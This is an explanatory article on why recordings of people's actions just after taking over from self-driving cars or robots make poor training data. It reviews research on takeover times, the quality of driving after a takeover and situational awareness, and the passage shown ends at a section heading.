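# Why what people do right after taking over from an AI is poor training data

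## What is a takeover, and why is it used as training data?

A takeover is the moment a person takes control from an automated system while it is operating. Drivers take over from cars that steer themselves, and operators take over from robots that fold laundry or assemble boxes. Many of these machines record what the person does next, and engineers train later versions of the system on the recordings, treating the person's actions as examples worth copying.

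Suppose a car is steering itself along a city street while its driver watches, and it begins to drift toward a parked van. The driver grabs the wheel, steers around the van and lets the car drive itself again a little later. The episode has five parts:

1. The system's error. The car begins to drift at second 0.
2. The intervention delay, which is the time between the error and the takeover. The driver has to notice the drift, decide that the car will not correct it, and move their hands. Here this takes two seconds.
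3. The first input. The driver turns the wheel at second 2, and this is the takeover itself.
4. The post-takeover period, which lasts until the person's control is back to their normal manual level. The driver steers too far, steers back, checks the mirror and finds a suitable speed. This ends at second 10.
5. Settled driving up to the hand-back, which is the return of control to the system. The driver presses a button at second 25.

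A correction is the recording from the takeover to the hand-back, whereas a demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task from the start. The correction in this example lasts 23 seconds, and the first eight are the post-takeover period. If the driver had handed back control after five seconds, the whole correction would have fallen within that period.

### Kinds of takeover

In a system-initiated takeover, the system signals that the person should take control, for instance with a chime and a message on the dashboard. This signal is called a takeover request, and the time between the request and the hazard or limit that prompted it is called the time budget. In a human-initiated takeover, the person steps in unprompted, as the driver did near the van. The delay before the takeover then depends on how soon the person notices that something is wrong.

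How closely a driver has to watch the road depends on the type of automation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021) provides the usual classification, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly. According to PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout on the levels, this person is still driving, even with their feet off the pedals. At Level 3, the car performs the whole driving task under limited conditions. The person behind the wheel is no longer driving and may look away, but has to respond to a takeover request ("When the feature requests, you must drive", in the words of a 2021 SAE International chart).

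Companies that test automated cars also employ safety drivers, who supervise a vehicle much as a Level 2 driver does, whatever level of automation the company is aiming for. Robot operators who watch a machine and step in when it fails are in a similar position.

The automation level doesn't determine who starts a takeover, since a Level 3 driver can also take the wheel unprompted. In the typical Level 3 case, though, a driver who was reading gets a warning and may know almost nothing about the traffic. In the typical supervised case, the driver may get no warning but should have been watching. Findings about one case may not hold for the other.

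### Imitation learning and compounding errors

A policy is the learned rule by which a system chooses actions from what it observes. In imitation learning, engineers train a policy to copy recorded human actions. The simplest form, behavioural cloning, uses pairs (s, a), where s is a situation and a is what the person did in it. Training adjusts the policy π to minimise the average of ‖π(s) − a‖². *DTCCL* (2025), a paper on automated buses, describes behavioural cloning as the common way to teach a policy general driving skills before it meets rarer cases.

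Copying alone tends to fail, because the policy's own actions determine what it observes next. Careful drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of a car about to hit the kerb. A policy trained to copy them makes a small error, drifts toward the kerb and reaches a situation its training data do not cover. It is then likely to make a bigger error. Researchers call this the compounding error problem.

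*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how much a policy's mistakes can compound. Let ε be the probability that the policy makes a mistake at any one step, measured in situations that the expert would visit, and let T be the number of steps. If mistakes had no after-effects, the policy would make about Tε of them. But a mistake at step t can throw the policy off the expert's path for all of the remaining T − t steps. Adding up these possible losses gives a bound of T²ε, and in some problems the number of mistakes does grow quadratically with T. For a policy that acts ten times a second for one minute, T is 600. If ε is one in ten thousand, Tε is 0.06 mistakes and the T²ε bound is 36.

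Ross and colleagues also showed the effect in two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, they trained a controller to copy a human player on a track the kart could fall off. More data did not reduce falls, because the player's laps were all very similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The policy that copied it often got stuck up against obstacles, where the program had never been.

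The quadratic bound suits discrete actions such as button presses. Steering and braking are continuous, and their worst case is more severe. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that the error of a smooth, deterministic policy can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system that damps out disturbances by itself. They also proved that plain copying works if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough spread of situations, which is a reason to want data from off the usual path. In the researchers' simulations, newer kinds of policy, such as those that commit to several actions at a time, reduced the problem.

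### DAgger and human-gated learning

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation) to get such data. Engineers first train a policy on demonstrations. They then run the policy, and an expert labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken. The engineers add these labels to the dataset, train a new policy on all of it, and repeat. In the racing game, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about 1,000 data points each.

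With enough rounds, the extra cost compared with the expert grows roughly as uTε rather than T²ε. Here ε is the policy's error in the situations it reaches itself, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. If the expert can recover quickly, u is small. However, the guarantee only compares the policy with whatever produced the labels, so a policy that copies poor labels well will still perform poorly.

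A planning program can easily label every situation, but a human driver would have to give the right steering angle while the policy drives, without feeling the car respond. Some versions of DAgger let the person's actions steer the car part of the time, but control then switches between the person and the policy at random. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that people perceive this as a lag in the controls and change how they steer, which makes the labels worse.

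Their alternative was human-gated learning, in which the policy acts until the person judges that it has entered an unsafe situation. The person then takes over, brings the system back to safety, and returns control when they choose. In their test car, the driver took over by turning the wheel and handed back control with a button. The training set grows only while the person is in control. Kelly and colleagues expected good labels because the person has uninterrupted control. They added in a footnote that the method does not suit tasks in which the person "cannot quickly identify and react to unsafe situations".

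Human gating also leaves out some labels that DAgger provides. A DAgger expert labels every situation the policy reaches, including the first moments of a drift toward a van. Under human gating, those moments have no label because the driver has not acted yet. Some researchers try to fill this gap using the timing of the takeover. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, treat the time when the person leaves the system alone as evidence that it was doing well enough, and the last stretch before a takeover as evidence that it was not. They also allow for marking the start of the correction as bad, because the car may already be in a poor position when the person takes over. Most methods use only the corrections, as Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) point out in *MILE*.

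Human gating is now part of training large robot models. Physical Intelligence used it in *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) to train robots that make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. The training data combined demonstrations, the robots' own attempts, and corrections by expert operators using remote control.

### Reward learning

An engineer can also use a correction to work out what the person wants. In reward learning, a system uses a person's behaviour to infer a function that represents what they value, then tries to maximise it. *Learning Robot Objectives* (2017) applies this to people who push a robot arm while it moves. A conventional robot treats the push as a disturbance and returns to its old path, so the person has to keep pushing. A reward learner starts with an objective that has unknown parameters, such as how much it matters to stay close to the table,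 and treats the push as evidence about them. After a push toward the table, it gives more weight to staying close and changes the rest of its motion. The inference needs a model of how people's actions relate to their wishes, and a clumsy push may mislead a learner whose model doesn't allow for clumsiness.

### Why engineers want corrections

Corrections come from situations where the system fails, which ordinary demonstrations tend to miss. *DTCCL* calls each disengagement, when a human driver overrides the system, a "high-value sample". *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026) gives the same reason for adding corrections to recordings of robots at work, which is that they enrich the data around failures.

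Takeovers are also easy to collect. According to the survey *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), practice on real robots takes time, equipment and energy, and often a person to supervise or reset the machine. When someone is already supervising the system, recording their corrections takes no extra effort. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used data from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai that automatically save the 30 seconds before and after every takeover. Removing faulty recordings left 11,162 takeover segments with about four million frames. Navigation accounted for 35.8% of the raw takeovers, lane changes for 33.5% and obstacle avoidance for 22.3%.

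### How a correction can mislead

Corrections can be poor examples because they start late, the person's first actions are clumsy or ill-informed, or there was nothing to correct. The evidence is much better for some of these faults than for others.

Lateness is the best-supported problem, and it is partly built into the arrangement, since a supervisor who waits for an error can only act after it. It especially harms policies that plan ahead. Ren and colleagues' model plans six seconds of driving at a time, so if it copies a recorded path that starts shortly before a takeover, it copies the system's own error followed by the person's late rescue. Even a faultless expert can be late. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a rule-based program as the expert in a driving simulator, and one trigger for its takeovers was a predicted collision less than a second away.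 They argue that training only on what follows the takeover produces policies with small safety margins.

People supervising robots also seem to take over late. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. The researchers estimated that the robot's actions were about equally good whether or not the person stepped in at that moment. Takeovers followed a stretch in which the robot's progress had stalled or reversed.

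A separate problem is that people may act clumsily or without enough information in the first seconds after taking over. A driver who grabs the wheel may turn it too far, or may swerve without knowing that there is a cyclist alongside. Many studies have examined this in drivers, but much of that work used simulators, so the size of the effect on real roads is less certain. There is less evidence from robots. Teegavarapu and colleagues scored each action against a well-trained policy and found that corrections were worse than ordinary demonstrations. But they scored whole corrections, so the result does not show that the first seconds were the cause, and the study had only eight participants. Amin and colleagues call stepping in "a disruptive event" and write that even expert operators cannot guarantee consistent quality, yet their training method marks every correction as good.

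A takeover may also be unnecessary. If a driver overrides a sensible lane change out of nervousness, a policy that copies the correction learns to avoid sensible lane changes. Drivers also take over for reasons other than danger. Since spring 2026, Tesla has required drivers who override its Full Self-Driving system to choose between Preference, Discomfort, Navigation and Critical, or to record a voice note, according to Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on 'Full Self-Driving'*. Some drivers told Electrek that they tap an option at random to clear the screen. *DRARL* (2025) describes a different filter, which checks for surrounding traffic that could explain the takeover and discards the case as "casual" if it finds none. This could also discard takeovers that had a good reason, such as a missed turn. Evidence on how often takeovers are unnecessary is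 the weakest of all, because nobody can observe what the car would have done if the driver hadn't taken over.

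## How quickly and how well do people drive after taking over?

In experiments, drivers usually turn the wheel or press a pedal two to three seconds after a takeover request. Their driving takes longer to settle, with most estimates between about ten seconds and most of a minute. In one test, most drivers left their lane during that time. Nearly all of this evidence comes from driving simulators, and most of it concerns takeovers that the system initiated.

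### How long drivers take to respond

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the time from a takeover request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button to take control. The studies' 520 average takeover times, one for each group of drivers under each set of conditions, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. At the slow end, drivers given a 60-second countdown took control about 20 seconds into it. Near the fast end, drivers who had to brake as soon as they saw a red stop sign took 0.87 seconds.

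Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of this variation with three methods:

1. Comparisons within studies. If an experiment tests drivers with and without a phone in their hands and keeps everything else the same, the difference between the two averages is the effect of the phone. However, only 4 to 17 studies made any one of these comparisons.
2. Correlations between studies. These use all the available averages, but they can mislead when two conditions tend to occur together. For example, takeovers that called for a more complex response were slightly faster, probably because they were also more urgent.
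3. A linear mixed-effects model. This estimates the effects of several conditions at once and allows for some studies having generally slower drivers than others.

The model predicts the logarithm of the takeover time T:

ln(T) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + study effect + error

Each x is 1 if a condition applies and 0 if it doesn't, and each b is the size of that condition's effect. Because of the logarithm, a condition multiplies the takeover time by e^b. For an urgent Level 3 takeover with an audible request, a driver looking at a fixed screen, and no other traffic to consider, the predicted time is 2.15 seconds. If the driver is holding the device instead, b is 0.231, so the time rises by a factor of 1.26, to 2.71 seconds. If the driver also has to allow for other cars, it rises by a further factor of 1.20, to about 3.25 seconds.

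The table shows how much several conditions changed the average takeover time. A plus sign means that drivers were slower.

| Condition | Comparisons within studies | Mixed-effects model |
|---|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s | +1.28 s (low instead of high urgency) |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
| Visual task, hands free | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| Other traffic | +0.49 s | +0.43 s |
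| Audible request | −1.41 s (against a visual request alone) | −0.51 s |
| Vibrating request | −1.41 s (against a visual request alone) | −0.35 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s | not in the model |

The within-study figures for traffic, sound and vibration each come from five or fewer studies, so they are less certain than the others. Age had no consistent effect, even though some experiments compared people in their twenties with people around 70.

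Drivers take longer to take over when the situation is less urgent, partly by choice. They use the spare time to check their mirrors or adjust their seat before they take control, so a long takeover time doesn't necessarily mean that the driver was unable to respond sooner. An earlier review by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, also shows takeover times rising with the time available. Average takeover times were 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds for time budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds.

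Practice also makes drivers faster. They took over about one second sooner the second time, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions. The published average times are therefore probably too short for an ordinary driver facing a first takeover request. They may better suit safety drivers and robot operators, who take over regularly.

### Slow drivers and sufficient notice

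An average can hide some very slow responses. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the average takeover time and its standard deviation, so drivers' takeover times tend to vary more in conditions where the average is slower. The averages also leave out people who never responded.

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton found an especially wide spread in takeover times when nothing was urgent, as when a driver is about to leave a motorway. According to Claims Journal (2017), 26 people aged 20 to 52 sat in a simulated car travelling at 70 mph and were asked to take over at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds. They were significantly slower when reading a newspaper than when monitoring the system. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, as reported in the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars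 crucial to safety* (2017). Eriksson and Stanton recommend designing for this whole range, because a car that allows only for the average driver will leave many people short of time.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles to find out how much notice is enough. They propose the takeover buffer, which is the time budget minus the takeover time. A negative buffer means that the system reaches its limit before the driver is in control. In Eriksson and Stanton's review, the buffers for time budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds come to 1.86, 1.95, 3.31 and 3.96 seconds. Drivers who got more notice responded later, but they also had more time left over.

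Liang and colleagues argue that the buffer should be small but positive. Too little notice can make drivers overreact, while a very early request may look like a false alarm. This is still a hypothesis, and experiments disagree about how much notice is best. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) lists one study in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' notice but most safely with seven. In another, six seconds gave the best reactions overall, and in a third, drivers understood the situation best with 16 to 30 seconds.

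Like Zhang and colleagues, a more recent review of 51 studies links takeover requests to faster takeovers and longer time budgets to slower ones. But it contradicts them by linking urgent requests to takeover times that are 36.7% longer, and heavier traffic to shorter times. Zhang and colleagues' result on urgency is more convincing, because it also appears within single experiments that vary how much time drivers have. Their result on traffic has less support, so the direction of that effect remains uncertain.

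There is much less evidence on human-initiated takeovers. Only 34 of the 520 averages that Zhang and colleagues collected came from tests without a takeover request, and even in those tests, timing started at a critical event the researchers had planned. Takeover times from such tests are therefore a poor guide to how long people take to intervene when an error develops gradually.

### Why a fast takeover can be a poor one

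Takeover time ends with the driver's first input, so it doesn't measure what happens afterwards. Many researchers count a takeover as soon as the steering wheel turns more than two degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10% of its range. Both a well-judged correction and a panicked swerve can pass these thresholds.

Fast responses are often rough. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered sharply. In the review of 51 studies, shorter takeover times went together with stronger acceleration and braking, harder cornering, more variation in lane position and moderately more crashes. Haste may not cause all of this, since an urgent situation calls for both a quick response and a sharp manoeuvre. Still, an engineer who kept only the fastest takeovers for training would probably collect many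 abrupt ones.

Researchers use several measures of takeover quality:

- Lane offset is the distance between the centre of the car and the centre of its lane. Studies often report the maximum. Some add up the offset along a stretch of road, which gives an area called the integral offset.
- Variability of lane position is the standard deviation of the lane offset. A car that weaves has a high value. A car that stays exactly half a metre too far to the left has a value of zero, although it is badly placed.
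- Steering corrections are small changes in the direction of the steering wheel. Researchers count how often the wheel reverses by at least one degree, or calculate how much of the steering consists of quick movements. A simpler alternative is the standard deviation of the wheel angle.
- Peak braking is the strongest deceleration after the takeover.
- Time to collision is the gap to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If a car is 30 metres behind another and 10 metres per second faster, the time to collision is three seconds. The minimum shows how close the driver came to a crash.
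- Crash rate is the share of takeovers that end in a collision.

None of these measures shows by itself that a driver did something wrong. Hard braking is the right response to a child in the road, and changing lanes to avoid an obstacle makes lane position more variable. Frequent steering corrections can mean that the driver is controlling the car carefully or struggling to keep it straight. A manual baseline, a recording of people driving the same stretch without using automation beforehand, is therefore valuable for comparison.

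Quality has received less attention than speed. *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 simulator studies, all of which reported takeover times, but only nine reported time to collision and only eight reported crash rates. Takeover times and crash rates were both lower in experiments that had no distracting task and used basic simulators, so such experiments can make takeovers look safer than they are.

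### How well drivers control the car

*Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favaro, Eurich and colleagues, 2019) compared drivers' takeovers with their own manual driving. Forty drivers took part in a simulator, though four dropped out with motion sickness. Each driver practised for about five minutes and then steered through an S-shaped curve by hand. The car then drove itself for up to 30 minutes while the driver watched the road. The automation failed at 55 or 65 mph, at the end of a straight section just before an identical curve. A recorded voice repeated "Danger! Take back control", and the car kept going straight until the driver steered.

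The lane was 3.6 metres wide and the car 1.9 metres, so the wheels reached the lane marking at a lane offset of (3.6 − 1.9)/2 = 0.85 metres. Favaro and colleagues measured the maximum offset over the first 150 metres of the curve, which takes five to six seconds at these speeds. It averaged 0.60 metres in manual driving and 1.45 metres after a takeover. Drivers also differed far more after a takeover, with a standard deviation of 0.94 metres instead of 0.24, and the largest offset was 3.94 metres.

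The car left its lane in 69% of the takeovers, yet all but one of the drivers believed they had stayed in it. Asking drivers whether a correction went well would therefore have been a poor way to find the bad ones. About 78% of drivers accelerated instead of braking after the failure, and about a third of these later said they had braked. The car may have slowed when the automation stopped, and some drivers may have been compensating, but Favaro and colleagues point out that this doesn't explain how strongly they accelerated. In one takeover, the speed peaked at 89.9 mph. A policy that copied these recordings could learn to speed up going into a bend.

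The average maximum offset more than doubled with speed, from 0.91 metres when the automation failed at 55 mph to 1.99 metres when it failed at 65 mph. Eight of the 36 drivers, all in the 55 mph group, kept closer to the middle of the lane after the takeover than they had in manual driving, judging by the integral offset. So a correction isn't always worse than the same person's ordinary driving, even in its first seconds.

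Some of the offset must come from late steering rather than bad steering. A car that goes straight for a distance d at the start of a bend with radius R ends up about d²/2R from the middle of its lane. Drivers most often began to steer about 1.29 seconds after the failure, and a car at 65 mph travels 37 metres in that time. The curve had a radius of 400 metres, so the car would be about 1.8 metres off centre before the driver began to steer, or 1.3 metres at 55 mph. These figures are overestimates, because they assume that the bend is at its sharpest from the moment of the failure, but they are about as large as the offsets that Favaro and colleagues measured.

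A driver who reacts late but then steers well provides a useful training example of how to get back into the lane, while a driver who oversteers provides a harmful one. The maximum lane offset can be the same in both cases.

Drivers do better with more notice and an easier road. Johns, Miller and colleagues, in *The Driver Has Control*, tested 47 students in a simulator. One group drove manually throughout. For the other groups, the car controlled the steering, the speed or both on parts of the course. It returned control on straight roads after a seven-second warning (a two-second voice message and a five-second countdown on the dashboard).

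Johns and colleagues analysed the first four seconds after each takeover. The steering wheel moved significantly more in the group whose cars had controlled only the steering than in the manual group, and no other pair of groups differed significantly. Variability in lane position did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.0645). These results only partly support the statement in their summary that lane keeping differed significantly between the groups.

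Even the difference in steering may be a side effect of the equipment. The simulator disconnected the steering wheel while the car steered itself. If the driver had turned the wheel in the meantime, the car jerked to one side when the simulator reconnected it. The wheel's position at that moment had a correlation of 0.90 with the variability of the driver's steering over the next four seconds.

The students also faced hazards 5, 10 and 15 seconds after they took over, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road or another car cutting in. Those who had used automation did not respond significantly later than those who had driven manually, or come significantly closer to the car that cut in. This is only mildly reassuring. Each group had only 10 to 14 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and even the earliest hazard came 12 seconds after the warning started, which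 gave drivers time to prepare.

Another simulator experiment gave drivers very little time to take over. While the car was going 45 mph, a voice announced "Emergency, automation off" and the driver had control at once. A construction site on a bend lay 2, 5 or 8 seconds ahead, and the driver had to steer between two rows of pylons. Three of the nine drivers with two seconds failed to stay between the pylons, while all the drivers with five or eight seconds succeeded. The standard deviation of the steering wheel angle was 0.65 radians with two seconds, 0.25 with five and 0.14 with eight. Six of the nine drivers in the two-second group got through safely, although the researchers wrote in their abstract that few did.

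These 27 drivers had no other task, and most of them watched the road. *Emergency, Automation Off*, a companion study with 30 distracted drivers, predicts that people will most likely be highly distracted when a car needs them to take over. Five seconds may not be enough for such drivers. The experiment with the pylons also had no manual baseline, so it shows that more time helps but not whether drivers with eight seconds were driving normally again.

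### Does a longer period of automation make takeovers worse?

Results are inconsistent on whether corrections get worse the longer a system has been in control. If they do, engineers could give less weight to corrections that follow a long automated stretch. In the experiment with the S-shaped curve, the maximum lane offset was significantly larger after 20 to 30 minutes of automation than after less than 10, but the integral offset, compared with each driver's manual baseline, showed no clear trend. The 36 drivers were spread over three durations, so each result depends on about a dozen people. The journal article on the experiment, *Quality of control takeover following disengagements in semi-automated vehicles* (Favaro, Seewald and colleagues, 2019), describes the effect of duration as non-linear and calls for more tests.

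Gruden and colleagues describe two other experiments, whose results also conflict. In one, drivers performed equally well after 5 and 20 minutes of automated driving, although their eyes were slower to respond after 20. In the other, a longer period of automation led to worse driving, and they suspect tiredness was the cause. If so, how long a person has been sitting in the car may matter more than how long the automation has been on.

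### How long the post-takeover period lasts

Researchers often say that drivers need about 40 seconds to regain stable control. The figure comes from *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014), a study that used a simulated motorway with gentle curves and a target speed of 70 mph. Depending on the condition, the automation switched off either after six minutes or when the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds or more. The driver then had control for a minute. Merat and colleagues divided this minute into five-second windows and calculated how much lane position varied and how much quick steering there was in each.

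In each condition, both measures were low for the first ten seconds after the automation switched off, rose sharply between 10 and 15 seconds, and became steady after about 35 to 40 seconds. When the automation had switched off because the driver was looking away, the driver's gaze also kept wandering for up to 40 seconds.

The paper supports the figure of 40 seconds, but that time is measured from when the automation switches off, not from when the driver takes over. Merat and colleagues interpret the steady first seconds as a lag of 10 to 15 seconds before drivers resumed control. If that is right, steering settled about 20 to 30 seconds after the takeover. They don't explain what kept a car at motorway speed so steady during the lag, so the exact moment of the takeover is unclear.

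Merat and colleagues report results for 37 drivers, but the degrees of freedom in their statistical tests imply that the analysis of lane position over time used only 20, and the analysis of steering 24. They had no manual baseline for this minute either. One of the three drives was called "Baseline", but the car drove itself for most of that one too. The 40 seconds are therefore how long driving took to stop changing, which isn't necessarily how long it took to return to normal.

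Gruden and colleagues arrived at a much shorter estimate. They combined two simulator experiments in which 58 people took over a total of 704 times on a busy city route, mostly at about 50 km/h. The drivers played a puzzle game on a smartphone until a beep and a countdown gave them five seconds' notice. They then had to handle a pedestrian crossing, a lane change at a large junction, a school area or a parking manoeuvre.

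The researchers calculated each measure in short windows that started every two seconds, beginning at the takeover. They considered a measure stable from the first window that did not differ significantly from any later one. Gaze direction settled after two seconds, pupil size after six and steering after eight. Speed settled after eight to ten seconds, because drivers first slowed down and then accelerated again. Heart rate took at least ten seconds. Skin conductance, which rises with stress, did not settle while they were measuring.

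This method cannot detect a long post-takeover period because it misses any changes after about 15 seconds. The last window began 12 seconds after the takeover, so a measure could seem stable from ten seconds onward by matching just one later window. The steering data also include the manoeuvres themselves, and a driver who has just finished changing lanes will turn the wheel less, whether or not they have recovered from the takeover. As in the study by Merat and colleagues, there was no baseline of manual driving.

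Gruden and colleagues collected other estimates, some lower and some higher than these. In three experiments by Kim and colleagues, drivers said "stable" when they felt in full control, which took 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds on average. People may well wait until the car has been steady for a while before saying so. Riahi Samani and Mishra found that the first ten seconds after a takeover request contained most of the information about its effect, but that unsafe driving became much less likely only after 20 seconds. The longest estimate is over five minutes, during which about a quarter of drivers spent more than ten seconds of every minute outside their lane.

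Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured and when they started timing. A driver can look at the road within two seconds and still be steering unevenly at eight. Timing from the takeover request or from the moment the automation switches off includes the driver's takeover time, which may be ten seconds or more if nothing is urgent. The driving task and the type of distraction also affect the results. A motorway at 70 mph leaves less room for steering errors than a city street, but a city street demands more manoeuvres. In a study by Choi and colleagues, which Gruden and colleagues also describe, mentally demanding tasks delayed the required lane change, while visual tasks made steering less steady after it.

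Measuring the post-takeover period directly would require a baseline of manual driving and at least a minute of data. Favaro and colleagues had the baseline but analysed only 150 metres of road. Johns and colleagues had a group that drove manually but analysed only four seconds of steering. Merat and colleagues recorded a full minute but had no baseline, and Gruden and colleagues had neither.

About ten seconds is a reasonable low estimate of how long steering takes to return to normal after a takeover, and 20 to 30 seconds is plausible on a fast road. The difference matters for recordings like those Ren and colleagues used, which end 30 seconds after each takeover. Two thirds of such a recording shows normal driving if the return takes ten seconds, but none of it does if the return takes 30.

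## Why is driving worse after a takeover?

Drivers may control a car badly after a takeover because they don't yet understand the traffic around them, or because their steering and braking no longer suit the car's speed and response. Experiments support both explanations, but it isn't clear how much each contributes. Part of the apparent decline arises because takeovers tend to happen when driving is difficult.

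The two explanations lead to different predictions. If drivers lack awareness, they should do better when they have been watching the road, even if they haven't touched the controls for an hour. Their mistakes should mostly be wrong decisions, such as moving into an occupied lane, and they should recover once they have had a good look around. If their steering is poorly tuned, watching should help much less, because they need to feel how the car responds. Their manoeuvres should be sensible but badly carried out, for instance because they turn the wheel too far and then back. Their driving should be worst when the car's speed or grip has changed since they last drove.

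### Situational awareness and the out-of-the-loop problem

Situational awareness is knowing what is around you, what it means and what will happen next. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, divided it into three levels:

1. Perception. The driver sees a van ahead with its brake lights on.
2. Comprehension. The driver realises that the van is slowing down and the gap is closing.
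3. Prediction. The driver expects to hit the van in about four seconds unless they brake or change lanes.

Each level builds on the one before. A driver who has just looked up from a phone may see the van at once but need a moment to judge how fast it is getting closer.

People are out of the loop when automation performs a task and they have stopped following or controlling it. In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995), people did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that automates decisions. When the program failed, low situational awareness was associated with slower decisions. How much awareness people lost depended largely on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it. If that is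 right, a driver can lose awareness while looking at the road.

A presentation by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, divides the out-of-the-loop problem into detecting that a system has failed and working out what state it is in. A takeover request solves the first for the driver, but in a human-initiated takeover the driver has to solve both.

### How researchers measure awareness

One way to measure a driver's awareness is the freeze probe, in which researchers stop a simulator without warning, blank the screens and ask questions such as where the nearest car was and whether it was catching up. They then compare the answers with what the simulator recorded. The questions can cover all three levels of awareness, but the freeze interrupts the takeover, so researchers can't see what the driver would have done next. The answers also include only what drivers can remember and put into words.

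Eye tracking doesn't interrupt the driver, but it shows only where the eyes are pointing. A driver can look straight at a car without registering that it is braking. The measurements are also often coarse. *Getting back into the loop* (Mole, Lappi and colleagues, 2019), a review of research on takeovers, reports that many studies count the driver's eyes as back on the road when they land anywhere on the windscreen. In one experiment it describes, only 35–55% of drivers' fixations were on the centre of the road 200 milliseconds after the takeover.

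### The order in which eyes, hands and understanding return

When drivers take over, they usually look back at the road before they steer, by about 1 to 2.5 seconds in the experiments that Mole and colleagues reviewed. The order is the same in manual driving, where drivers look into a bend about a second before they turn the wheel.

How soon drivers take control depends partly on whether they are holding something. Like Zhang and colleagues, Shi and Bengler (2022), in *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities' Characteristics on Takeover Performance*, found that having to put something down delays a takeover more than a visual task does. How closely the task's mental demands resembled those of driving made very little difference. A long takeover time may therefore be better evidence that a driver's hands were full than that they understood the situation poorly.

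Understanding probably returns last, although the evidence for this is indirect. Mole and colleagues cite an experiment by Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf in which visual distractions hardly changed how soon drivers put their hands on the wheel or their eyes on the road, but did affect how well they steered afterwards.

### What happens when drivers can't see the road

If a lack of awareness is the main problem, hiding the road before a takeover should make the driving that follows much worse. In *Coming Back into the Loop*, Louw, Markkula and colleagues (2017) tested this with five groups of 15 drivers in a moving-base simulator. While the car drove itself at 70 mph on a motorway, a grey layer that the researchers called fog covered the screens for three of the groups for 100 seconds. The fog was translucent for one group and opaque for the other two, one of which also answered quiz questions.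 The remaining two groups had a clear view, and one of them had to repeat numbers aloud.

When the fog cleared, a flashing symbol prompted drivers to check the road and decide whether to take over. This happened six times per drive. Two of those times, the car ahead braked hard three seconds later, and the driver had another three seconds to act before a crash. Louw and colleagues measured when drivers switched off the automation and when they began a clear attempt to avoid the car. The table shows the average times from when the fog cleared.

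| Condition | Takeover | Start of avoidance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 3.70 s | 4.95 s | 1.25 s |
| Clear view, repeating numbers | 4.11 s | 4.93 s | 0.82 s |
| Light fog | 4.13 s | 4.68 s | 0.55 s |
| Heavy fog and quiz | 4.39 s | 4.96 s | 0.57 s |
| Heavy fog | 4.53 s | 5.10 s | 0.57 s |

Drivers who had seen less took over later, but they did not start to avoid the car significantly later or crash more often. They also did not seem to steer or brake less appropriately. In every group, drivers reacted more sharply the closer they were to a collision.

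These results count against the idea that drivers stay unaware for long, but they don't show that awareness is unimportant. Every driver had a clear view for three seconds before the danger began and had only one car to deal with. An earlier analysis by the same group found that differences in where the drivers looked had disappeared within two seconds, so drivers may have caught up in time. A busy junction would take longer to understand, and a real emergency may not allow three seconds. Louw and colleagues also left out 26 of the 150 emergencies, including 13 in which the car drifted slowly into another lane and 11 in which the driver skidded. This was reasonable because they couldn't tell when or how these drivers had meant to respond, but it removed some of the worst driving.

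The crashes give some support to the awareness explanation. Sixteen of the 124 emergencies analysed ended in a crash, and each was the first emergency that the driver faced. Every driver who crashed had started to respond when the time to collision was already below about 3.3 seconds, and had only braked. Some drivers who responded equally late steered around the car ahead. The drivers who crashed had correctly braked harder as the danger grew, but they had chosen a manoeuvre that could no longer work. None of them had taken control before the car ahead began to brake, whereas drivers had done so in 13 of the emergencies without a crash, most often in the group with a clear view and no other task.

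### What happens when drivers watch without a warning

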